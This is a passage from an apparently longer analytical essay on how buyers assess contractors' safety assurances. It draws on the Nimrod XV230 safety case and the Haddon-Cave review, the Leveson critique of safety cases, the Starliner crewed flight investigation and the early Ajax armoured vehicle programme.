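British industry widely adopted safety cases after 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities" (quoted in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*). The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod was already more than 30 years old.

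Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which looked after the fleet in service, managed the task and carried out the third phase, in which it decided what to do about the risks BAE had left outstanding. QinetiQ, a company formed in 2001 from most of the ministry's research agency, acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

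Analysts normally classify a hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. A hazard stays "open" until someone has shown that the aircraft's design or the crew's procedures control it well enough. BAE finished its phases with 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

The project team then classed H73 as "tolerable". Since a fire there could destroy the aircraft, that rating could be justified only if a fire was very unlikely. Army Technology reported that George Baber, the RAF officer who led the team, told the inquest that the assessment had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and that the grade should have been higher. A BBC report, reposted on the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the grading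 to a meeting in August 2004. Baber also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings and a hot air pipe in the same compartment.

Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire. By the rule of three, we could be 95% confident that the rate of such fires was below one in 100,000 hours. But if only a tenth of those hours came from flights that included refuelling in the air, we could be equally confident only that the rate for those flights was below one in 10,000 hours. The record was also a weaker guide because the aircraft was ageing and the RAF had used it much more heavily since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan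 and Iraq.

Another, more specific warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. BAE had handed over its work by then, but the project team had not finished the safety case. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call". The team could have reopened H73 and asked whether "improbable" was still credible.

### How three organisations approved the work

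At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and that for many of them it had recommended only "further work". He later told nuclear engineers, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), that the customer signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

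BAE's silence only partly explains the approval, because the customer had BAE's reports and its project team did not read them carefully. The team had given the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. Following its own safety management plan would have given the team another chance to notice the gaps, but it did not do so.

QinetiQ, which had the title of independent adviser to the ministry, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The representative it sent to the critical meeting was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ had also never established what its role was. Haddon-Cave separately criticised the project team for failing to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, so nobody was auditing it independently.

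A quick look would very likely have exposed the problem. With 40% of the hazards open, someone who read five entries picked at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard. Reading ten would have raised the chance to over 99%.

Involving three organisations may have made each of them less careful. Suppose each would miss a serious fault 30% of the time when doing its own checks. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss the fault less than 3% of the time. If two of them simply trusted the first, all three would miss it 30% of the time, but the paperwork would still carry three signatures and look just as reassuring.

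In the review's summary, Haddon-Cave assigned "substantial responsibility" for the failure of the safety case to BAE and to the project team, and a share to QinetiQ. He singled out three managers at BAE, three members of the project team and two QinetiQ managers. He also criticised two senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation.

Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE had been "a company in denial" during the review, according to the news report *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. A later company statement, evidently BAE's, accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its internal procedures and apologised unreservedly (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). This admitted less than the charge that managers had knowingly kept information from the customer. QinetiQ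 promised to learn from the review and appointed a retired High Court judge to oversee its own investigation, according to the announcement *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*. The ministry apologised to the families, and had already admitted in court papers in March 2009 that XV230 was not airworthy.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. No one can prove that, but in 2004 the ministry could have adopted either of two remedies that it used later. It stopped refuelling the fleet in the air after another Nimrod leaked fuel in November 2007, and in 2009 it took aircraft out of service to replace hot-air ducts and fuel seals.

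### What an intelligent customer would have noticed

Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team failed "to act as an 'intelligent customer' at any stage" and had "outsourced its thinking". The team could have caught some of the problems without engineering expertise, although failing as an "intelligent customer" usually suggests a shortage of engineers. Any careful reader could see that work on a hazard marked "open" was unfinished, and the team could have refused to accept it.

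Judging H73 did require technical knowledge, because challenging the word "improbable" meant knowing how often Nimrods leaked fuel and how often their ducts failed. The maintenance engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base in Scotland, were the most likely to know this. None of them took part in writing the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few knew it existed.

BAE knew more about how the Nimrod was meant to work, but the RAF was better placed to know what 30 years of use had done to it, which reverses the usual information asymmetry. BAE based its analysis on the design, and the ministry did not supply the operating experience that would have corrected it. The ministry had also neglected its own data. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave (2009) points out that nobody was tracking trends in fuel leaks or analysing past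 duct failures. Adding engineers to the project team would have helped less without such records.

### Cuts and the argument over when the decline began

The same chapter attributes the team's inattention to years of savings and reorganisation that began with a defence review in 1998. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, and parts of the safety system disappeared during these changes, including the post of RAF chief engineer, full airworthiness audits and the inspectorate of flight safety. A former senior officer told the Nimrod Review that by 2004 staying on top of budgets had replaced staying on top of airworthiness as the way to get ahead.

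An internal team warned in July 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from staff at Kinloss ten years later.

Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior supervision above him. His team had to deliver savings, support two wars and keep the aircraft flying past their planned retirement because the replacement, the Nimrod MRA4, was late. If the MRA4 had arrived on time, XV230 would probably not have been flying in 2006. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

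Critics of the review think it blamed the wrong generation of officials. An anonymous web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the decline in airworthiness management began with an RAF supply policy of 1987, issued in January 1988, and that Haddon-Cave received evidence of this and left it out. On this account, Baber should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date, and he did more than they had by commissioning one.

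A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, says that the RAF cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991, which would leave about 37% of the original budget. The critics consider it unjust that Haddon-Cave praised the RAF's chief engineer of the early 1990s but criticised General Sam Cowan, who ran the logistics organisation from 1999, for presiding over a 20% savings target.

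Both pages are one-sided, and neither settles what the budget figures covered. But some of Haddon-Cave's own findings indicate that the system was already missing the danger before 1998. All three design flaws were in the aircraft by about 1989, and the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s caused little alarm at the time. The two accounts could both be partly right, since the later cuts may have further weakened a system that was already weak. If the critics are right, restoring what existed in 1997 would not have been enough to fix the problem.

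### Risk cases and the Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod was an extreme example of a common problem. Military safety cases were too long and hard to understand, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed rather than in their current state. The consultants who wrote the safety cases worked in back offices and might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors checked whether the team had followed the process but not whether the safety argument was sound.

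Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". He meant the new name to stop authors from assuming that the system was safe and then looking for evidence to support that. A risk case would be short and easy to understand, with its length in proportion to the danger. The regulator and the armed services would write it instead of paying the manufacturer to, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. He drew on two safety specialists at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where they were not.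 They also warned against reconstructing, decades later, the safety case that the original designers should have written.

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. It created the Military Aviation Authority, with an independent body to audit air safety, and planned to have it in place by 5 April 2010 (Ministry of Defence's *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009)). Ministers also ordered a review of the ministry's contract conditions with industry, according to Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched*. But they rejected the proposed new name for the safety case, and the authority still requires a "safety case". The definition in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* requires evidence that an aircraft is both safe to operate and "being operated safely", which makes it harder to leave out the operators.

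Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, praised the new Military Aviation Authority. The authority's audits later found that people involved in buying new aircraft understood safety cases poorly, which led it to commission research that was completed in October 2016. Too often a safety case was still a store of documents with no argument connecting them. The authority deserves credit because its auditors looked at the substance and published what they found. But after six years with a dedicated regulator, the fault that Haddon-Cave had described remained, and the authority noted that aircraft often entered service with restrictions as a result.

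### Leveson's case against safety cases

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, doubts that better use would be enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she examined what evidence regulators should demand before they certify a dangerous system, and opposed making safety cases the basis of regulation in the United States.

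Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She also thought it unrealistic to expect regulators to have the expertise to judge a new argument for every system. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which designers must follow rules drawn from past accidents.

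Other engineers also worry about bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Diagrams can make the problem worse. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, the top box usually states that the system is safe, and the boxes beneath it break that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. In its basic form, the layout has an obvious place for support but none for doubt. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams that were yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

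The Nimrod is good evidence for Leveson's view. A rule against putting fuel couplings in the same bay as an unprotected hot pipe would have barred the design without any debate about whether a fire was improbable. An inspector could have applied it with a torch and a checklist. But someone has to write the rule first, and rules drawn from past accidents help less with new kinds of system. The Chinook Mk3's hybrid cockpit, for example, had no accident record to draw on. British regulators had moved away from detailed rules in the 1970s partly because the rules could not keep up with new technology.

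### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson also argued that good evidence for the benefits of safety cases is missing. She wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil and gas, had experienced "much higher accident rates". The claim attracted attention in the American debate after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. Wilkinson called it a "bold statement" in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review*, written for the consultancy Noetic Group.

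Comparing industries cannot show much about whether safety cases prevent accidents, because governments tend to demand them where the work is already dangerous. Those industries could have more accidents than others even if safety cases prevented many. A better study would compare similar sites with and without safety cases, or follow the same sites before and after a change in the law, while allowing for other changes made at the same time. Major accidents are so rare that even such a study might take decades to give a clear answer.

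In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, reviewed the objections to safety cases. They rejected some as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk and that the question of whether safety cases are effective remains largely unanswered. They also observed that the same question applies to every other safety activity. This is a fair point against singling out safety cases, but it does not help a regulator decide whether to pay for one.

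### Writing the objections into the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identified resemble those Haddon-Cave found, and treats both as criticisms of how people use safety cases in practice. If that is right, changing the practice could help. Researchers' main proposal is to make people who write safety cases record each reason their argument might be wrong, which some call a "defeater", and then either answer it with evidence or admit that they cannot.

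For H73, the method would start with the claim that fuel would not catch fire in the dry bay. The obvious evidence was 30 years without such a fire. An opponent could reply that refuelling might push fuel into the bay by a route the original designers had not considered, that couplings leak more as seals age, and that gaps in insulation leave hot metal exposed. To answer, the author would need to trace the overflow path, produce leak records and inspect the insulation on real aircraft. The opponent could then ask what would put out a fire, and the author would have to admit that nothing would. An open objection like this is harder to overlook than a missing classification because readers can see what could go wrong.

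Writing down objections does little good if the author chooses only easy ones, so the method needs a challenger who wants to find faults. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommended to his audience, Kelly wrote that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to criticise its assumptions, and that the critic's skills are too often missing.

A good challenger can make a large difference. In the earlier invented example, a contractor's assurance raised the buyer's confidence only from 70% to 73%. If a challenger then exposed half of the unsafe systems and rejected none of the safe ones, a system that passed would be about 85% likely to be safe. A challenger who behaved as QinetiQ did would leave the figure at 73%, and might do harm if the buyer believed the system had been properly scrutinised.

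A challenger's effectiveness depends mostly on how the review is organised. The challenger needs time to read the evidence, access to the people who operate the system and the authority to delay approval. It also helps if whoever pays for the review wants to hear bad news. QinetiQ was advising a project team that was under pressure to finish, and neither had much to gain that year from reopening BAE's work.

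Leveson and her opponents disagree less about this than it first appears. In a summary of their disagreements posted to the *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* discussion, one participant wrote that safety cases are no substitute for competent review and increase the need for "strong adversarial review". The participant thought that all safety work needs such review, while Leveson held that firm rules reduce the effort it takes. The choice between safety cases and rules therefore depends partly on how many capable reviewers a government can find. If there are few and the technology is well understood, rules are the safer option. But nobody yet knows which rules to write for the AI models that developers now prepare safety cases for, so a government that cannot find capable reviewers for them has no equally good alternative.

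## The Starliner spacecraft: relying on the contractor's own engineering data

The team responsible for the Nimrod had the contractor's analysis but did not read it carefully. NASA, the American space agency, bought flights on Boeing's Starliner capsule under terms that gave its engineers much less of the contractor's analysis. In June 2024, the capsule's first crewed test flight took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station for a planned mission of 8 to 14 days. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and after a summer of tests and arguments, NASA flew it back to Earth without the astronauts, 93 days after launch. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025, after 286 days in space, in a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

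An independent team spent most of 2025 investigating, and NASA published the team's report on 19 February 2026. NASA blacked out many technical details, some at Boeing's direction. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA blacked out less of the findings about management, which draw on 66 interviews.

### Fixed prices, two suppliers and insight

After the space shuttle's last flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz capsule for as much as $90 million each. It set up the Commercial Crew Program to replace them. Private companies would design, own and operate the new spacecraft, while NASA would set the safety requirements, certify that each spacecraft met them and pay for flights. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and with SpaceX for $2.6 billion. NASA wanted two different designs so that a fault in one would not leave it without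 a way to reach the International Space Station. Both firms agreed to be ready by 2017 and missed the date, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor.

A fixed price gives a contractor different incentives than the cost-plus-fee terms of the Future Imagery Architecture satellites did. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that Boeing had to absorb most of Starliner's extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025. A fixed price protects the taxpayer but makes checking more expensive for the firm. In the earlier hypothetical satellite contract, $30 million of extra testing cost the contractor $20 million in lost fee, whereas under a fixed price it would cost the contractor the whole $30 million.

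NASA's engineers were to rely mainly on insight, watching Boeing's work without directing it, much as the Pentagon had done under Total System Performance Responsibility. The limits were tightest at the start, when changes would have been cheapest. Early agreements barred NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the points they did raise, according to a passage of the investigation report reproduced in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*. NASA still had to decide whether the finished spacecraft was safe enough for its astronauts.

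### Warnings from the uncrewed flights

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. Its mission clock was wrong, so the guidance software could not determine when to fire the engines to reach the right orbit. The capsule fired its thrusters far too often, used up much of its propellant and never reached the space station. Ten thrusters also failed. NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", and said it would check Boeing's repair plan independently and interview employees about the company's safety culture.

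In August 2021, during a countdown test for the second flight, 13 of the 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. (Oxidiser is the liquid that lets fuel burn without air.) Boeing replaced the service module, the section behind the cabin that holds most of the propulsion system. The flight took place in May 2022 and went mostly to plan, but three more thrusters failed.

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote in a letter to staff that the investigations of both flights often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault and fixed that, or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly" (Isaacman, 2026, *Message from Jared Isaacman*). In some cases engineers had got even the immediate cause wrong.

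This could have happened with the thrusters. In 2019, the wrong clock made them work much harder than they should have, and there were ten failures. The clock error did not explain why hard work made thrusters fail, but the problem might have seemed solved once Boeing had corrected the clock. A crew in difficulty near the station might also need to work the thrusters hard. The 2022 failures happened without the clock error, which should have further weakened the case for blaming the clock. According to The Space Review's account of the investigation, tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits to which Boeing had qualified them.

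Spare thrusters protect a crew only if the thrusters fail for separate reasons. If a spacecraft has eight thrusters that each fail on 10% of flights, and the failures are unrelated, five or more will fail together on about one flight in 2,300. If heat causes all the failures, each thruster might have an 80% chance of failing on the one flight in eight that runs hot, and no chance of failing on the others. Each would still fail on 10% of flights, but five or more would fail together on about 12% of them. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so engineers have to find the cause of the failures to know whether the spares will help.

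### What failed near the station

Five of the service module's thrusters failed during the approach in June 2024. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only weak control over some of its rotation. Controllers and the crew got four of the five working again, and the capsule docked. The investigators endorsed the decision to continue, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

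The investigators identified several probable causes (SpaceQ, 2026). Some of the oxidiser had turned to vapour before it reached the thrusters, so they received less of it. Teflon seals in the valves had also bulged into the path of the liquid and restricted the flow. The guidance system's many firing commands added to the strain. When a thruster performed too poorly, the spacecraft's fault-detection system shut it off. The investigators found that Wilmore's manual flying during part of the approach had not specifically contributed to the failures.

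There were three other problems:

- Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked. The investigators thought the most likely reason was that the oxidiser had degraded the seals. Helium pressurises the propulsion system.
- A thruster on the crew module, the part that returns to Earth, failed during the empty descent. The leading theory was corrosion by an acid that formed from leftover propellant and carbon dioxide. Only one thruster remained for that direction of control, and losing it would have killed anyone on board.
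- The system for leaving orbit could not survive two separate faults, as NASA required. The flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

The missing redundancy in the system for leaving orbit is the most worrying of these problems for a buyer. Heat damage and leaking seals may show up only in a realistic test, but an engineer can find missing redundancy by tracing a design on paper. Boeing's and NASA's reviews both missed this flaw for years.

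### Parts outside their tested limits

Engineers qualify a part by testing a copy under conditions at least as harsh as those they expect in use. The result applies only within the range they tested. A valve that works at 80°C after 1,000 openings may fail at 110°C or after 5,000 openings.

Starliner's engineers relied too much on designs that others had approved for different uses, according to Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test*. The Chinook Mk3's buyers had drawn the same kind of conclusion from the Dutch helicopters. A thruster may behave differently in a more crowded compartment, where nearby thrusters add heat, or when software fires it more often. The investigators recommended qualification tests that better represent mission conditions, and more frequent recording of in-flight measurements to make faults easier to detect and diagnose.

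NASA knew part of this before the crewed flight. It had approved exceptions to its requirements, which are common on space projects, and had accepted the risk of thruster trouble without settling the question of heat. The investigators concluded that this misrepresented how serious the danger was. But Isaacman also wrote that the design compromises and weak testing went beyond what NASA fully understood, so the agency had accepted a risk without knowing how big it was.

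Boeing's suppliers held some of the missing knowledge. The investigators found that Boeing had relied on subcontractors without overseeing them closely enough, which left gaps in hardware testing. A buyer who depends on the prime contractor's data cannot see what the prime contractor has failed to ask its suppliers. People also complained of "selective data sharing" between NASA and Boeing, and NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded from important decisions.

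NASA's contract gave it limited rights to Boeing's data from flight simulator training, but NASA never exercised them and so did not fully analyse the failures that had occurred in the simulator, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Unlike the Chinook's buyers, NASA had some right to see the contractor's data, but such a right improves safety only if someone on the buyer's side has the time and the instructions to use it.

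### Who had to prove what

NASA had faced a similar problem with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

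While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. They needed the photographs to do this, but had to show there was a danger before they could get them.

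The board also criticised NASA's dependence on contractors. During the 1990s NASA had handed much of the shuttle's daily work to a company owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin and had cut its own staff, leaving it with fewer engineers able to check the contractors' conclusions. Boeing engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The engineers mentioned this limit in their presentation, but managers took the analysis as reassurance.

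Some of the people interviewed by the Starliner investigators felt that the burden of proof was reversed during the summer of 2024, so that NASA had to show that the capsule was too unsafe to bring the astronauts home, instead of Boeing having to show that it was safe. One compared opposing the majority view to "pushing a rock uphill". Another said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed", as quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). These are recollections of a bitter argument, and the investigators presented the reversal as some participants' perception. NASA had no written rule that required it.

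The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose an agency will accept a one-in-200 chance of losing a crew, and its engineers can only estimate that the chance is between one in 1,000 and one in 50. If the contractor must prove that the flight is safe, the crew does not fly, because the risk may be four times the limit. The crew does fly if the engineers must prove that the flight is unsafe, since the risk may be well under the limit. This second rule also rewards a contractor for having less data, because greater uncertainty makes it harder to prove that a flight is unsafe.

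NASA eventually made the cautious choice and returned Starliner without its crew. It had two advantages over Columbia's managers. The astronauts were safe on the station, so engineers had weeks to test-fire thrusters on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico, and SpaceX could bring the crew home. Starliner landed successfully, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. But one more thruster failure would have killed them, and nobody had predicted the failure that left the capsule in that position.

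### The wish to keep two suppliers

The investigators named three root causes, all organisational: NASA's hands-off approach, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture in the Commercial Crew Program of putting having two successful suppliers ahead of technical rigour.

Witnesses routinely said that the programme's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. The schedule added to the pressure to launch. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, which he said had caused "decision fatigue". When a launch always seems to be a few months away, a year-long test looks like an unreasonable delay, even if the launch slips by several years anyway.

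Having a second supplier is a sensible goal, and SpaceX's capsule showed why when it brought Wilmore and Williams home. But a spacecraft is a backup only if it is safe to use, so if NASA lowered its standards to get a second supplier, it would still have only one capsule it could trust. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA, had put this more cautiously in a report quoted by The Spokesman-Review. It accepted that a reliable second provider could be a benefit, but wanted NASA to keep reviewing whether the overall risks were acceptable.

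### Why NASA called it a Type A mishap

NASA at first declared no mishap, and the Commercial Crew Program investigated its own flight. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision, while the inspector general attributed it more to ambiguous rules. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

NASA classifies an accident as a Type A mishap if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed vehicle or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner qualified because it lost control near the station and because the costs came to about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold. Some news coverage grouped it with the losses of Challenger and Columbia, which were also Type A mishaps, but the category also included a NASA research aircraft that had recently landed with its wheels up, injuring nobody.

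Declaring an event a Type A mishap makes an independent investigation mandatory and puts the event in the database that later engineers search. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, thought a prompt declaration would also have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew should return.

Boeing sent nobody to the news conference. In a statement, it thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes". The company did not dispute the findings, but it also did not address the criticism of its leadership (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Isaacman assigned "a considerable portion of the responsibility" to NASA, which had accepted the vehicle and launched the crew. He promised "leadership accountability", but when reporters asked what that would mean, he talked about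 past failures instead.

### Whether insight was to blame

SpaceX worked under the same programme for $1.6 billion less, and NASA certified its Crew Dragon capsule in 2020. By February 2026, SpaceX had launched 13 crewed flights for NASA. Zimmerman, a space historian who favours private enterprise, concludes that "freedom isn't the problem here. Boeing is." He thinks closer supervision would punish good companies for a bad one's mistakes, and that NASA should stop buying from Boeing instead.

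Insight alone cannot have produced an unsafe spacecraft, or Crew Dragon would have had the same trouble. But a weaker contractor's spacecraft could have been safe under oversight and unsafe under insight. In the invented figures below, each design starts with 100 serious faults. The careful firm finds 95 itself and the careless firm finds 70. Government engineers then find 60% of the remaining faults under oversight and 20% under insight.

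| Contractor (invented figures) | Faults left by the firm | Left after government oversight | Left after government insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Careless firm | 30 | 12 | 24 |

Replacing oversight with insight leaves two more faults in the careful firm's spacecraft and twelve more in the careless firm's. Zimmerman is right that the choice of contractor matters more in this example, since the careful firm's spacecraft has fewer faults under insight than the careless firm's has under oversight. But a buyer needs to know which firm is careful before it can choose how closely to watch them.

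NASA guessed wrong about that. The inspector general found that the agency was initially overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used parts that had already flown. Steve Stich, who manages the Commercial Crew Program, acknowledged in 2020 that NASA had perhaps given more attention to SpaceX's newer methods and too little to Boeing's traditional ones. In the table's terms, NASA may have come closer to oversight with SpaceX, the more careful firm, and closer to insight with Boeing. The investigators also found that NASA had applied the two approaches inconsistently.

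SpaceX differed in other ways besides the closer attention it received. It had been flying an uncrewed cargo version of its capsule to the station since 2012, so it could find faults on many flights with nobody on board. It also makes much more of its own hardware, so it has fewer subcontractors to keep track of. When a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test in April 2019, engineers could examine the wreckage. Starliner's service module burns up on the way home, so nobody could take its failed thrusters apart.

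With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed. The shuttle's history is also a reason not to simply return to the old ways, since NASA supervised the shuttle much more closely than Starliner and still lost two crews. Asked about SpaceX, Isaacman said NASA should decide how closely to check a company's work based on what is critical to the mission, regardless of the company's past success. That approach would at least have avoided the mistake of trusting Boeing because it was familiar.

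### NASA's engineers and Starliner in late 2026

On 6 February 2026, two weeks before he released the Starliner findings, Isaacman ordered NASA to restore its "core competencies" and reduce its "over-reliance on outsourced engineering and staffing". The results will take years to judge. The inspector general warned in June that staff shortages could further hinder oversight and delay Starliner's certification. His office has also opened an audit of NASA's strategy for bringing engineering work back in-house.

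*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reported that NASA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. One was to get access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. Another was to delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified. The inspector general had questioned $127.9 million in NASA payments for flights that might never take place.

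In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from six Starliner flights to four. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it intended to use its options on the other two, and it expected to spend $359 million on the new work, including certifying a new rocket, according to Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026). Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's work in low Earth orbit, said that Boeing could not start spending on the extra flights until she authorised them. One of NASA's reasons for keeping Boeing was that SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon eventually, as Weigel explained in CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*. That is a good reason to want a second spacecraft, but the investigators had blamed that same wish for distorting judgements of risk.

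The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry cargo and no crew. As of late October, it was due to launch in January 2027 (Emily B, 2026, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*). Boeing has changed the service module to keep the thrusters cooler, and the flight will test whether that works. NASA hopes to put astronauts on the following flight in 2028, but Isaacman has said the agency will not do so until engineers understand and correct the technical causes.

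Some of the most important repairs will not be ready for the cargo flight. Boeing and NASA will finish redesigning the thruster valves afterwards, and Boeing will also fit new thrusters and batteries to the crew module, according to ExecutiveGov's *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan*. Unless NASA adds another uncrewed flight, Starliner will first use these parts in space with astronauts on board. In that case, NASA will have to judge the parts from ground tests and analysis, the kinds of evidence that did not settle the question of heat before 2024.

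## The Ajax armoured vehicle: safety assurances that did not match the known risks

Unlike NASA's engineers, who could not see enough of Boeing's data on Starliner, the British Army had evidence about its Ajax armoured vehicles that did not depend on the contractor, because its own soldiers were riding in them and falling ill. Officials twice went ahead despite warnings. In 2020 the Army began training a cavalry regiment on Ajax after its trials staff had objected in writing to the safety controls. In November 2025, after assurances from senior officers and officials that Ajax was safe, a minister announced that it was ready for operations. Within three weeks, more than 30 soldiers had fallen ill on an exercise.

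Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles. One has a turret with a 40-millimetre cannon, and the others carry troops, commanders, engineers and repair crews. The Army ordered them as replacements for a fleet that by 2021 was more than 40 years old. General Dynamics Land Systems UK, the British arm of an American defence firm, assembles them at Merthyr Tydfil in south Wales. In 2014 it agreed to supply 589 of them for a fixed price of £5.5 billion.

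### Building the vehicles before proving the design

A manufacturer normally builds and tests prototypes before it starts production, but the Ajax contract let the two stages overlap. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), committing to production early secured the ministry £600 million of savings and a further £125 million discount. Officials also thought that General Dynamics would be less likely to run late if it invested in its factory early.

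This could have worked for a vehicle that needed only small changes to an existing design, but the reviewers found that Ajax relied on a range of new technologies and needed a lot of testing first. Testing fell behind, and nobody delayed production to match. The ministry had planned for the two to overlap by three years and four months, but the overlap grew to seven years and nine months, according to the National Audit Office (2022). By then General Dynamics had built 324 of the 589 hulls.

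The government's own project reviewers warned in 2017 that the overlap between testing and production might lead to unplanned refits and repeated tests. The overlap also put more people at risk, because soldiers were training on the first production vehicles while others were still testing the design.

The ministry was poorly placed to question the plan. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes more than 15 years in which the Army and the ministry failed to complete armoured vehicle projects. As a result, both government and industry lost expertise. RUSI argues that a government in that position has to rely on companies' claims about what they can deliver for a fixed sum.

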